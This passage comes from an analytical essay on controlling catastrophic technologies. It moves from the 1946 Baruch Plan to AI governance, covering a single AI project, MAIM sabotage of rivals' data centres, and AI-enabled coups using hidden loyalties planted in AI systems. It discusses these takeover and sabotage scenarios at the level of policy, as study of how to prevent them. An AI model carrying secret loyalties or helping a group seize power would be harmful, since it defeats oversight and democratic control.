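The monopoly would make cheating much easier to recognise. Under a simple ban on bombs, a new uranium mine isn't evidence of cheating until somebody finds out what the ore is for. Under the plan, any mine or plutonium-producing reactor that didn't belong to the Authority would be illegal, and starting one would be a "red light". The Authority would also do its own research because, as Barnard and colleagues pointed out, nobody can search intelligently for a factory without knowing the principle it works on.

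The plan also had to allow for a state sending soldiers to seize an international plant, so the Authority would spread its plants and stocks among different countries. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and other states would have facilities on their own territory from which to respond. One of the consultants' criteria was that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the scheme collapsed.

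The plan was also designed to give other governments time to respond. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state that diverted fuel from one of the permitted power reactors might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs, far longer than the hours or days in Bostrom's worst cases.

### The mistake about denatured fuel

That estimate relied partly on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with something that spoils it for bombs but not for reactors. The consultants thought this would work for both uranium-235 and plutonium, and that undoing it would require complex installations and considerable skill. Doubts arose within two weeks of publication. On 9 April 1946, the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, had called its leading scientists together to assess how much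 safety denaturing offered.

Denaturing, or mixing in isotopes that make nuclear material unsuitable for bombs, works for uranium but not for plutonium. If uranium-235 is diluted with the common isotope uranium-238, a bomb-maker has to enrich it again. The unwanted isotopes that build up in plutonium in a power reactor make a bomb harder to design, but a competent state can still build one, and the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. A state with a plutonium-fuelled power reactor would therefore have held potential bomb material under a licence that classed it as safe.

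Barnard and colleagues warned that new methods might make denatured material usable, and they wanted the Authority to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous work. But moving the line would have been difficult, because it would have meant taking reactors away from governments that had already paid for them and whose citizens relied on the electricity. A control plan that permits the safe parts of a technology needs a way to withdraw permission later, when the users have become a powerful interest group.

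### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

The plan described how the world would learn of a violation but gave much less detail about what would happen next. President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch added that violators would face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

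The worry about the veto was reasonable. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a joint action. Suppose five states each have a veto, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to punish a real violation. The chance that at least one refuses is then 67 per cent.

The Soviet Union disagreed, and Andrei Gromyko gave its reply at the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 19 June, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. His government wanted a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing ones, all of which were American. It refused to give up the veto, its main protection in an organisation where the United States had many more allies. It also regarded an authority that owned mines and plants on Soviet soil as an intrusion into its economy.

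The order of the steps gave Moscow a further reason for suspicion. In its letter with the original plan, Acheson's committee explained that international control would begin with raw materials, then extend to production and finally to explosives. The United States would decide for itself when to stop making bombs. Other countries would therefore have handed over their uranium while the Americans kept their weapons and most of their secrets. The committee worried even about sharing the information needed for the opening negotiations, which it estimated might save a well-equipped nation as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme.

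On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for a report based on Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto, and it went no further.

It isn't clear that the original version would have fared better. Baruch's demand about the veto made the plan easier to refuse, but countries already disagreed over who should disarm first. The leader in a technology wants to keep its advantage until control is working, while everyone else wants the leader to give it up before they submit to control. Any proposal to centralise a technology after one country has taken the lead will probably have the same problem. Governments later settled for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the dangerous activities in national hands under inspection.

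### Which few hands?

An international authority could hold central control, though other holders are possible. Bostrom suggests that such an authority might even keep its own nuclear arsenal to deter any state from attempting a breakout, which would make it difficult for anyone to resist the authority itself. He also expects that an institution so remote from ordinary citizens might seem less legitimate than a national government and might become sluggish or drift away from the public interest.

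A dominant state could do the same job without a treaty. In their paper on superintelligence policy, Bostrom and colleagues say that one way to prepare for catastrophic coordination failures might be to prefer paths of development that give some actor a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to stabilise the world if necessary. In principle, this would satisfy conditional stabilisation. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme, though even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to do so. In the early 1960s, Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but again held back. Even if that restraint was welcome, it suggests that a dominant state can't be relied on to use its power against a new danger, and such a state may also use its power when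 there is no danger.

Others would prefer a joint project, usually modelled on CERN or Intelsat. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, does no military work and publishes its results. It is a good model for sharing costs, but a project that published everything would spread the capability it was meant to contain. CERN also has no power to stop a country from building its own accelerator.

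Intelsat began in 1964 as an American-led consortium to run a global communications satellite system. Countries voted according to their investment, so the United States started with a majority, which it lost as the organisation grew. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have proposed Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. A leading country that would refuse equal votes might accept this arrangement, and the others would get a share of something they couldn't build alone. This would partly solve the problem that defeated Baruch's plan, because the leader would not have to surrender its advantage at the start. But states with small shares would have to trust that their influence would grow before the project made its most important decisions.

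### One AI project or several

For AI, the question has become whether governments should merge the leading companies' efforts into a single project, which might be American, Western or international. Hadshar and her colleague Tom Davidson set out the arguments for and against a Western project.

Supporters of a centralised AI project expect better security and a longer lead. Thieves would have fewer places from which to steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system. Pooling chips and researchers might put the project further ahead of foreign rivals, and with a year's lead, it could spend several months on safety without falling behind. Merging the AI companies would also end the race between them.

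Each of these advantages is uncertain. The most capable foreign intelligence services would concentrate on a single project. Companies that no longer compete may work more slowly, which would shorten the lead. Excluded governments would see the merger as a bid for supremacy, so the race between companies might give way to a more dangerous race between states.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put great weight on the danger of provoking rival states. They discuss a US congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, which they picture as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and open to attack, with a staff that would necessarily include many Chinese nationals. They argue that China would not wait to see whether the project gave the United States lasting dominance or escaped human control, since either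 outcome would threaten China's survival. They expect such a project would usually lead to extreme escalation.

This objection is strong against a national project that seeks dominance, but weaker against an international one that includes China. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the international option only briefly, noting that policymakers have shown less interest in a "CERN for AI" and that it recalls the Baruch Plan. An inclusive project would remove the motive for an attack, but its members would have to agree on who controls the result. In 1946, governments could not agree on who should control even uranium mines.

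### Rivals who can stop one another

Hendrycks and colleagues think that control of this kind already exists, although no central body holds it. Each great power can sabotage another's AI project, so none can safely try to dominate the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage. If it saw a rival trying to dominate, it could covertly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. Defence is difficult, because a large underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

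They want governments to make this situation safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them. Inspection would help states tell an ordinary commercial service from a dangerous project. They also suggest a joint off-switch as an alternative to separate acts of sabotage. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence first could also block the attack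 meant to stop it. Above all, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start the war that MAIM was supposed to prevent. He adds that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on striking first.

MAIM is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival considers the risk unacceptable. The most alarmed government would therefore decide for everyone. The effect is small with two great powers, but it would grow as more states learned to sabotage data centres.

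Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would still gather intelligence on the other and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience through better cybersecurity, dispersed data centres, stronger infrastructure and a population prepared for disruption.

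Mazarr and the defenders of MAIM disagree mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single advance gives anyone complete supremacy. If he is right, there is never a good moment for sabotage, and resilience has time to work. But if AI systems start to improve themselves so fast that a small lead becomes overwhelming within months, a promise of restraint would be difficult to keep. His plan also has no way to stop a rival that is about to lose control of its system.

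### What is in force and what is in reserve

These designs differ greatly in how much control they impose from the start. Some restrict development before any catastrophe threatens, using part of the control that others hold in reserve.

| Design | In force from the start | Held in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal authority | A monopoly on all dangerous work | Action against a state that breaks the monopoly |
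| A few monitored DNA companies | Limits on who may make DNA | Refusal of newly dangerous orders |
| Dominant state | Its dominance, but no particular restriction | The power to impose control on everyone |
| Single AI project with a ban on rivals | The ban | A decision to slow down or stop |
| Joint project like CERN or Intelsat | Nothing that binds outsiders | A pause in the project's own work |
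| Mutual sabotage | Espionage and threats | Attacks on a rival's project |
| Mazarr's mutual restraint | Promises not to attack, and stronger defences | Retaliation after an attack |

The first two are the most attractive because they restrict a narrow activity and leave the public largely alone, but they depend on a good chokepoint. A single AI project with a ban on rivals resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal authority in form, but it would monopolise something much more useful to a government than a uranium mine. A joint project that doesn't restrict outsiders keeps the option of wider control only if its members also agree on a way to stop everyone else.

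### The danger from whoever holds the centre

Keeping development in few hands could leave a single actor in control. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might use AI surveillance to create an unshakable totalitarian regime. People inside the project, or a few officials who supervise it, could pose the same threat.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would enable a very small group to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader could replace them with machines loyal only to himself. The head of an AI project could also build hidden loyalties into systems that the army and government later adopt. Or a small group might keep the most capable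 systems for itself, to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers. Bostrom and colleagues had earlier raised a similar concern, that automated security could help a regime survive without the support of the wider elite or the public.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to adopt and enforce rules against such uses, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to limit their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

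Some of these safeguards would work in a single project. Auditors can examine one system as effectively as five, provided that the project's leaders can't dismiss them. Other safeguards need several developers. A government can't buy from independent suppliers after it has merged them, and a legislature that wants to check one system's advice against another's needs a second system built by different people.

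The formula for the unilateralist's curse gives a rough estimate of how much a complete merger of developers would reduce risk. If each developer has a 1 per cent chance of making a disastrous decision, going from a hundred developers to five cuts the chance that at least one does so from 63 per cent to 5 per cent. Merging the five into one cuts it only to 1 per cent, and removes every competitor that might have noticed or resisted a seizure of power. The merger looks much better if the five are in a race that raises each one's chance to 18 per cent, although an agreement among them to slow down would also reduce that risk and keep the competitors in place.

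## The case for spreading capability and investing in defence

Some people reject central control altogether, even when a government promises only to hold it in reserve, because someone might use it to seize power. They would let many people develop a technology and spend money on defences against attack. They think a central controller may cause the catastrophe it exists to prevent, whereas independent groups can catch one another's mistakes. They also think defence can often outpace attack if enough people work on it.

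### The controller as a source of risk

In The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Max Borders imagines a lonely engineer editing genes in his garage, about to release a deadly bacterium. Most people would want the government to license and inspect such work. Borders objects that nobody regulates the regulators, and that states have committed all the largest mass killings. He quotes Edmund Burke, who asked how people were to be "defended against the Governors" they had appointed to protect them. The question is fair, even though Burke later said he had written the passage as satire.

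Borders's main example is Covid-19. He thinks it may well have come from government-funded research at a laboratory in Wuhan. If so, licensed scientists did what the man in the garage was only planning. This is conjecture, because nobody has established where the virus came from. Still, an agency that oversees dangerous research can also pay for it, or fail to notice that a laboratory is careless. The record of mass killing is weaker evidence than it looks, because so far only states have had the means to kill millions, and we don't know what individuals would do with the same means.

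Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, makes a milder case in *d/acc* (2025). He complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates caused a lasting political backlash. He also thinks that armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that governments would exempt them from safety rules.

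Many independent centres are safer than one when a single group that is right can correct the others, but more dangerous when a single mistaken group can ruin everybody. The formula behind the unilateralist's curse applies to both cases. If each of ten independent agencies has a 20 per cent chance of spotting an error, the chance that at least one spots it is 89 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance of making a disastrous decision, the chance of disaster is also 89 per cent.

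### Hanson's reply to Bostrom

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger policing and world government, on the grounds that people already know them well. The economist Robin Hanson objects to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that if Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance in extreme futures, somebody should look equally hard for new harms.

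Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He has yet to see a data series with a rising trend for guns, germs, hacking or any of the many other threats people worry about. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who compared weapons by their theoretical lethality per dollar. Sandberg found that the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb were about equal, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

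A reader of the post points out that lethality per dollar leaves out theft, because a thief doesn't pay for a bomb's development. A more serious problem is that "easy nukes" would come from a single discovery. A chart of individual destructive power drawn in August 1933, a month before Szilard's idea, would have given no warning. The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker reason to rule out a sudden jump.

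Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", and that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly. He would prioritise improving how governance works, so that having more of it does less harm.

### Antidotes in the urn

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would be a mistake even if preventing catastrophe were the only goal, because it would make catastrophe more likely.

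He argues that to suppress dangerous inventions for centuries, a world state would first have to stay in power, so it would crush dissent and hold back any industry that might produce rivals. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, so it would search for dangerous technologies while stopping others from looking for defences against them. It might not even try to reduce the risk. Governments already subsidise farming and fossil fuels despite the damage, because small organised groups profit, and a world state could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people.

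Tabarrok favours more invention because he thinks every black ball probably has an antidote somewhere in the urn. Cheap vaccines might defeat an engineered virus, for example, and easy nukes would do less damage if people lived far apart. The more balls people draw at once, the better the chance that they have the antidote when they need it. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the black ball half the time. If they draw five at a time, it comes before or with the black ball 72 per cent of the time. Faster drawing also helps, because doubling the pace of invention cuts a ten-year wait for the antidote to five.

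A critic replied that inventing an antidote doesn't make anyone safe until people have it. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while a defence may have to work everywhere, all the time. Tabarrok answered that he meant antidotes cheap enough to counter the threat, such as a vaccine at $1 a dose against a virus that costs the attacker $5 per infection. But if the virus is contagious, the attacker pays only for the first few infections, and the victims spread the rest. Inventing antidotes faster also doesn't speed up the factories that make them or the clinics that give them to people.

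Other critics said Tabarrok had misrepresented Bostrom by implying that Bostrom thinks even a small chance that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true requires continuous surveillance of everyone on earth. Bostrom does not claim this. Tabarrok admitted that his wording had been careless, but pointed to Bostrom's summary for policymakers, which says that a general capacity to deal with dangerous inventions would need worldwide real-time surveillance.

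The critics are right about this, since that sentence describes what full protection would require without recommending it. But the correction doesn't answer Tabarrok's main objection. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis gives at least some reason to strengthen surveillance, and Tabarrok denies this because he expects the surveillance state to cause more catastrophes than it prevents.

### Differential development and defensive acceleration

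In 2002 Bostrom himself proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. This makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because a vaccine is more useful before the virus than after it. He advises scientists to work on monitoring outbreaks or detecting secret weapons programmes, for example, rather than on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. The principle requires some clue in advance about which inventions are dangerous, so Bostrom has to suppose that the balls in his urn model have textures that partly reveal their colours.

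Tabarrok is happy for researchers to choose their own projects in this way, but he distrusts governments that choose for them. A ban on laser enrichment would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want fuel for power stations, more reliably than it would stop North Korea. A ban might also suppress an antidote by mistake. These objections apply more to bans than to subsidies, because a government that funds the wrong vaccine mostly wastes money.

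Buterin's version relies much more on speeding up than on slowing down. He first set it out in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he wants people to build defensive technologies for a decentralised society rather than give governments control of AI. He calls this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world today, and Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator he co-founded, launched a programme based on it.

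Buterin explains each part of the name by what would happen without it. If people spread powerful technology without favouring defence, either they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect them and then stays in charge permanently. If they favour defence but centralise it, everyone suffers from the centre's mistakes. If they try to slow progress, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats most gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, citing nuclear non-proliferation.

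His test for a good technology is therefore stricter than Bostrom's. A device that let one government look inside every laboratory might protect people very well, but it would fail his test because it would also give that government more power. An air filter passes both tests because it protects people without giving a government more power.

Somebody has to pay for air filters, though, and people can benefit from clean air without paying. Buterin admits that avoiding central points of control gets in the way of many business models, and that the leading projects in vaccines and most of the other fields he cares about are proprietary. He has helped design funding schemes that don't depend on a central planner. In the latest, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their answers to thousands of other cases. Some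 people complained that an earlier scheme had become a popularity contest. A government could tax people and buy the filters, so decentralised defence may still need government funding.

### What particular defences would stop

Buterin illustrates defensive acceleration with a story set in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already helped stop two potential pandemics. When a third virus appears, people update the software in their pocket air testers within a day, and any modern medical facility will be able to make a vaccine within weeks. Most people just rely on filtered air. About 60 per cent wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends after two months.

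An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would normally infect four people. Filters halve this to two, and if 60 per cent of people take precautions that stop them from infecting anyone, it falls to 0.8. But if each would normally infect six people, the same measures leave 1.2, and the outbreak grows. Several partial defences together can stop an ordinary virus, but they may not stop a weapon, because its designer would aim for a virus that spreads more easily.

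| Defence | What it protects against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | A known pathogen, once people have had the dose | The weeks or months before that, and attacks with several pathogens at once |
| Air filtration | Much of the airborne spread indoors, even of unidentified pathogens | Spread by touch, food, water or insects, and very close contact |
| Early outbreak detection | A disease spreading unnoticed | The outbreak itself, and pathogens the tests aren't looking for |
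| Software hardening | Break-ins that exploit programming errors | Stolen passwords, bribed or deceived staff, and old equipment that nobody updates |

The most worrying gap in defence is the wait for a vaccine. In 2020, nearly eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus genome and Britain's first vaccinations outside trials. Early detection lets vaccine-makers start sooner, and filtration slows the spread of the disease while they work.

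For software, Buterin puts some hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, although an attacker can still exploit a bad specification. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it.

A defence can replace central control without stopping every attack. If filters and vaccines reliably kept the worst possible pandemic below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the technology behind it would be a grey ball. The pandemic would still be terrible, but on Bostrom's argument the technology would no longer justify a High-tech Panopticon.

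### Mapping technologies and studying would-be destroyers

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks there is more to do before anyone turns to Bostrom's two remedies, preventive policing and global governance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he offers two proposals as additions to these remedies rather than criticisms of them.

The first is to look into the urn. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies as a branching tree, showing what each one depends on and where the dangers are. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but understands how the main groups fit together and which are likely to fail. Forecasters could combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations to build the map. It would make differential development much easier. But it would also show attackers where to look,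 just as Szilard's warnings spread his secret in Bostrom's story, and somebody would still need the authority to block the dangerous technologies.

The second proposal concerns the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If so, oppressive surveillance could create more such people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. He proposes resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged.

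The effect is plausible, but a novel can't show how large it is. Bostrom thinks that even halving the number of would-be destroyers, his "apocalyptic residual", would do little to reduce the risk from type 1 technologies. Ćirković replies that this would still buy time. But if Bostrom is right, doubling their number would raise the risk only slightly, so the vicious circle matters much less unless surveillance multiplies it many times over.

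### Open AI models

For AI, the most direct way to spread capability is to publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Supporters argue that outsiders can then look for flaws that the developer missed or concealed. Hospitals and small software companies can also use the model to defend themselves without asking permission. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company withdrew them from everyone, which it couldn't have done if people already had copies.

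Buterin shares many of these values, and criticises the closed-source norms that let biotechnology companies resist public scrutiny. He proposes what is in effect a tax on control, under which developers would owe the public less if they gave up control of their systems. But he complains that many enthusiasts for decentralised AI give too little attention to defence, and he expects the most powerful models to remain closed anyway. Some people who want a way to slow AI down also favour wide access to existing AI. For example, one of Fist and colleagues' tests for preparatory policies is that they should ideally speed up the spread of existing capabilities.

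Nobody can recall an open model once it is released. That protects users from an arbitrary order to withdraw or restrict it, but it also defeats a justified one, so the option of centralised control over that model ends on the day of release. How much this matters depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones, and on the field. In cybersecurity, openness may well help defenders more than attackers, because a software company that finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Nobody can update the human immune system that quickly, so openness is much riskier for models that could help design a pathogen. Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing the strongest systems with several independent groups, which would provide some of the scrutiny that openness allows without giving everyone a copy.

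### When attack stays cheaper

This position is hardest to defend for a technology that favours attackers however far defence advances. Bostrom says differential development can't solve this problem on its own. If attackers still have the advantage at technological maturity, when a civilisation has reached nearly all the capability it ever could, better timing only postpones the disaster. He thinks nuclear weapons may be an example, since there may never be an affordable way to stop their explosions from doing unacceptable damage.

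States have lived with nuclear weapons partly by threatening retaliation. Bostrom argues that deterrence would fail if individuals had comparable weapons, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker, because some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would not be deterred by punishment.

Costs could also overwhelmingly favour the attacker. Vaccinating eight billion people at $1 a dose costs $8 billion. If a new virus cost $10,000 to design, an attacker could release ten for $100,000, and vaccinating everyone against all ten would cost $80 billion. General defences such as filtration are much better, because the same filter can catch all ten. The only known equivalents for nuclear explosions are living far apart or in very strong buildings.

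Supporters of decentralised defence can answer that nobody has shown that such a technology exists in a form individuals could use. Tabarrok assumes that it doesn't. In his model, a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, and the only danger comes from the order in which technologies are discovered. He argues that beneficial technologies so greatly outnumber civilisation-destroying ones that each destructive one can have its own antidote. But a million useful inventions may include none that stops a particular weapon. He also mentions the idea that any technology cheap and powerful enough to destroy civilisation could be used to build a much sturdier one, but concedes that nobody has confirmed such a theory.

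Tabarrok's own calculations show that the long run of safe inventions is only mildly reassuring. If humanity has made about a billion inventions, and every 100,000 of them carried a 0.007 per cent risk of catastrophe, it had a roughly even chance of surviving this long. He projects that by 2200 people might be making three billion inventions a year. At the same risk, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving that year. The true risk could be far lower, or zero, but past survival isn't enough to establish that.

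The only conclusive proof that an individual could devastate civilisation might be someone doing it, so waiting for proof is a poor policy. But if a government could act on any danger that nobody had disproved, it could justify almost anything.

If very dangerous AI might be only a few years away, Buterin would supplement defence with other measures, starting with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would accept a way to pause industrial-scale AI hardware worldwide. He regards both as stopgaps because a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer did five years earlier, so the defences would have to be ready by the time ordinary hardware catches up.

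## The case for control capacity with limits built in

Buterin designed his worldwide pause on AI hardware so that nobody could aim it at one company or country. People who hold this fourth position apply similar thinking to control in general, and would accept a power to stop a dangerous technology if its design made the intended use easy and every other use hard. They would rather have no system than one without working limits. Bostrom also wants safeguards, but he thinks control capacity might be worth having even if it raised the risk of tyranny.

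The limits can be legal or technical. A legal limit forbids officials to do something and relies on courts, legislators and colleagues to enforce the ban, while a technical limit makes them unable to do it. For example, a rule that two officers must agree before launching a missile is a legal limit, and a launch panel with two keyholes too far apart for one person to reach both at once is a technical one.

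### Emergency powers that run out

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman worked out one of the most detailed legal designs in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack produced repressive laws, the laws failed to prevent the next attack, and politicians then passed harsher ones. He wanted governments to have strong powers for a short time, mainly to detain suspects without the usual evidence. The powers would then lapse unless legislators voted to extend them, by a larger majority each time.

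| Stage | Who must agree | How long the powers last |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The executive alone | One week, or two if the legislature is not in session |
| First vote | A simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60 per cent | Two months |
| Third vote | 70 per cent | Two months |
| Later votes | 80 per cent | Two months each time |

After six to eight months, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to work partly because cautious politicians can vote for the powers straight after an attack, when opposing them would be unpopular, and vote against them later without looking weak. A president who knows he will soon need his opponents' votes also has a reason to use the powers mildly.

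An ordinary sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, is much weaker. Israel's emergency declarations last at most a year, but a simple majority can renew them indefinitely, and Ackerman noted that the country had been in a state of emergency since its creation. Poland's constitution goes to the other extreme, allowing ninety days and one extension of sixty, after which the emergency must end even if the danger remains. Ackerman thinks this invites a government to carry on illegally in that case.

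South Africa has a simple version of his ladder of rising majorities. A simple majority in parliament can start an emergency and extend it once, for up to three months, but each further extension needs 60 per cent. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have kept renewing an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes. This is why he wants the required majority to rise to 80 per cent.

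### Who declares, who watches and who pays

The Roman Republic separated the people who declared an emergency from the person who used emergency powers. The Senate proposed a dictator, and one or both of the consuls, Rome's chief executives, appointed him. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had reason to resist unless the danger was real. According to Ackerman, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed in office beyond the six-month limit.

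He doesn't want to copy this, because it would mean replacing an experienced prime minister in the middle of a crisis. Instead, he would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, and the majority would choose each chair from three opposition candidates. The government would have to give the committees every document immediately. Without this rule, the ladder could backfire, because a government that needs its opponents' votes has a strong reason to hide its mistakes from them.

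Innocent detainees would receive compensation from the security services' own budget, which would give the services a reason to find out quickly whom they were holding by mistake. In 1988 the US Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American interned during the Second World War, which Ackerman calculates was worth only $3.36 for each day of a two-year detention, after allowing for interest. Canada's Emergencies Act already requires compensation for people injured by emergency measures. A similar rule for dangerous technologies might compensate a laboratory for the weeks it had to stay closed and make officials think harder before closing it.

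Other parts of the design suit dangerous technologies less well. Ackerman would let a government declare an emergency only after an actual attack. He argues that security services always describe threats as serious and their evidence is secret, so a government could claim a "clear and present danger" whenever it liked. This rule is sensible for terrorism, which he doesn't regard as a threat to the existence of Western democracies. But the first use of a black ball might devastate civilisation, and a power available only afterwards would be useless. He would probably accept a different rule for that case, because he thinks constitutions should treat different emergencies differently. For example, he praises Canada for requiring parliament to renew a public-order emergency every 30 days and a war emergency every 120 days.

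The other difficulty is that a dangerous technology doesn't go away after eight months. A government could use the time to pass a permanent law, but in most countries that needs only a simple majority. A party with 55 per cent of the seats could lose the vote to renew its emergency powers and then put the same powers into an ordinary law. Constitutional rights would prevent this for detention without evidence, but they might not for closing laboratories or rationing computer chips. The ladder would need a matching rule about permanent laws that grant those powers.

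Some lawyers reject the whole approach. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) open *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, their reply to Ackerman, by complaining that "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" in order to save it has become fashionable. Ackerman answers that if respecting liberty leaves a frightened country's government unable to act, politicians will sacrifice liberty anyway.

### Structured transparency

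Ackerman's committees have to see secret information to check how officials use it, and their members could then misuse it themselves. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the recursive oversight problem. It arises because people who receive a copy of something can usually do whatever they like with it, and because it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. For example, a woman who shows her driving licence to prove her age at a bar also shows the doorman everything else printed on it.

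Structured transparency means designing a system to enforce rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. With a bomb-sniffing dog, for example, the handler learns whether a bag contains explosives but nothing else about its contents.

Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. Suppose a government office checks laboratories' orders against a secret list of dangerous materials.

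| Part | What it guarantees | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People who process information can't read it | The office can't read the orders |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the data | Published totals don't reveal who ordered what |
| Input verification | The information is genuine | The office checks the order that the laboratory really placed |
| Output verification | The processing is correct | An auditor can confirm that the office ran the agreed check |
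| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules without the agreed consent | Several parties must approve any change to the list |

Cryptography can now do much of this. With secure multi-party computation, for example, several parties can calculate an answer together from data that none of them can see in full. An auditor could search a company's accounts for signs of fraud and learn only the result of the search. These methods need a lot of computing or a lot of communication between the parties, and in 2020 they still lacked the general-purpose software needed for wide use.

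In principle, a government could use these tools to build a version of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon in which officers could watch a flagged video feed only after several independent bodies had agreed. People would have more privacy than in the original, but false alarms would still be a problem. If eight billion people wore the tags and the software raised one false alarm per million wearers per day, the independent bodies would receive 8,000 mistaken requests a day and would probably start approving requests without reviewing them.

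Handlers can retrain a sniffer dog to find something else. In the same way, somebody could change the instructions of software that recognises the assembly of a virus so that it recognises a banned book, and the cryptography would protect that search equally well. Trask and colleagues admit that their tools are "morally agnostic", and that people must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal. Flow governance is therefore the most important of the five parts for a control system, because it determines who can change the instructions.

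### Checking a warhead without learning its design

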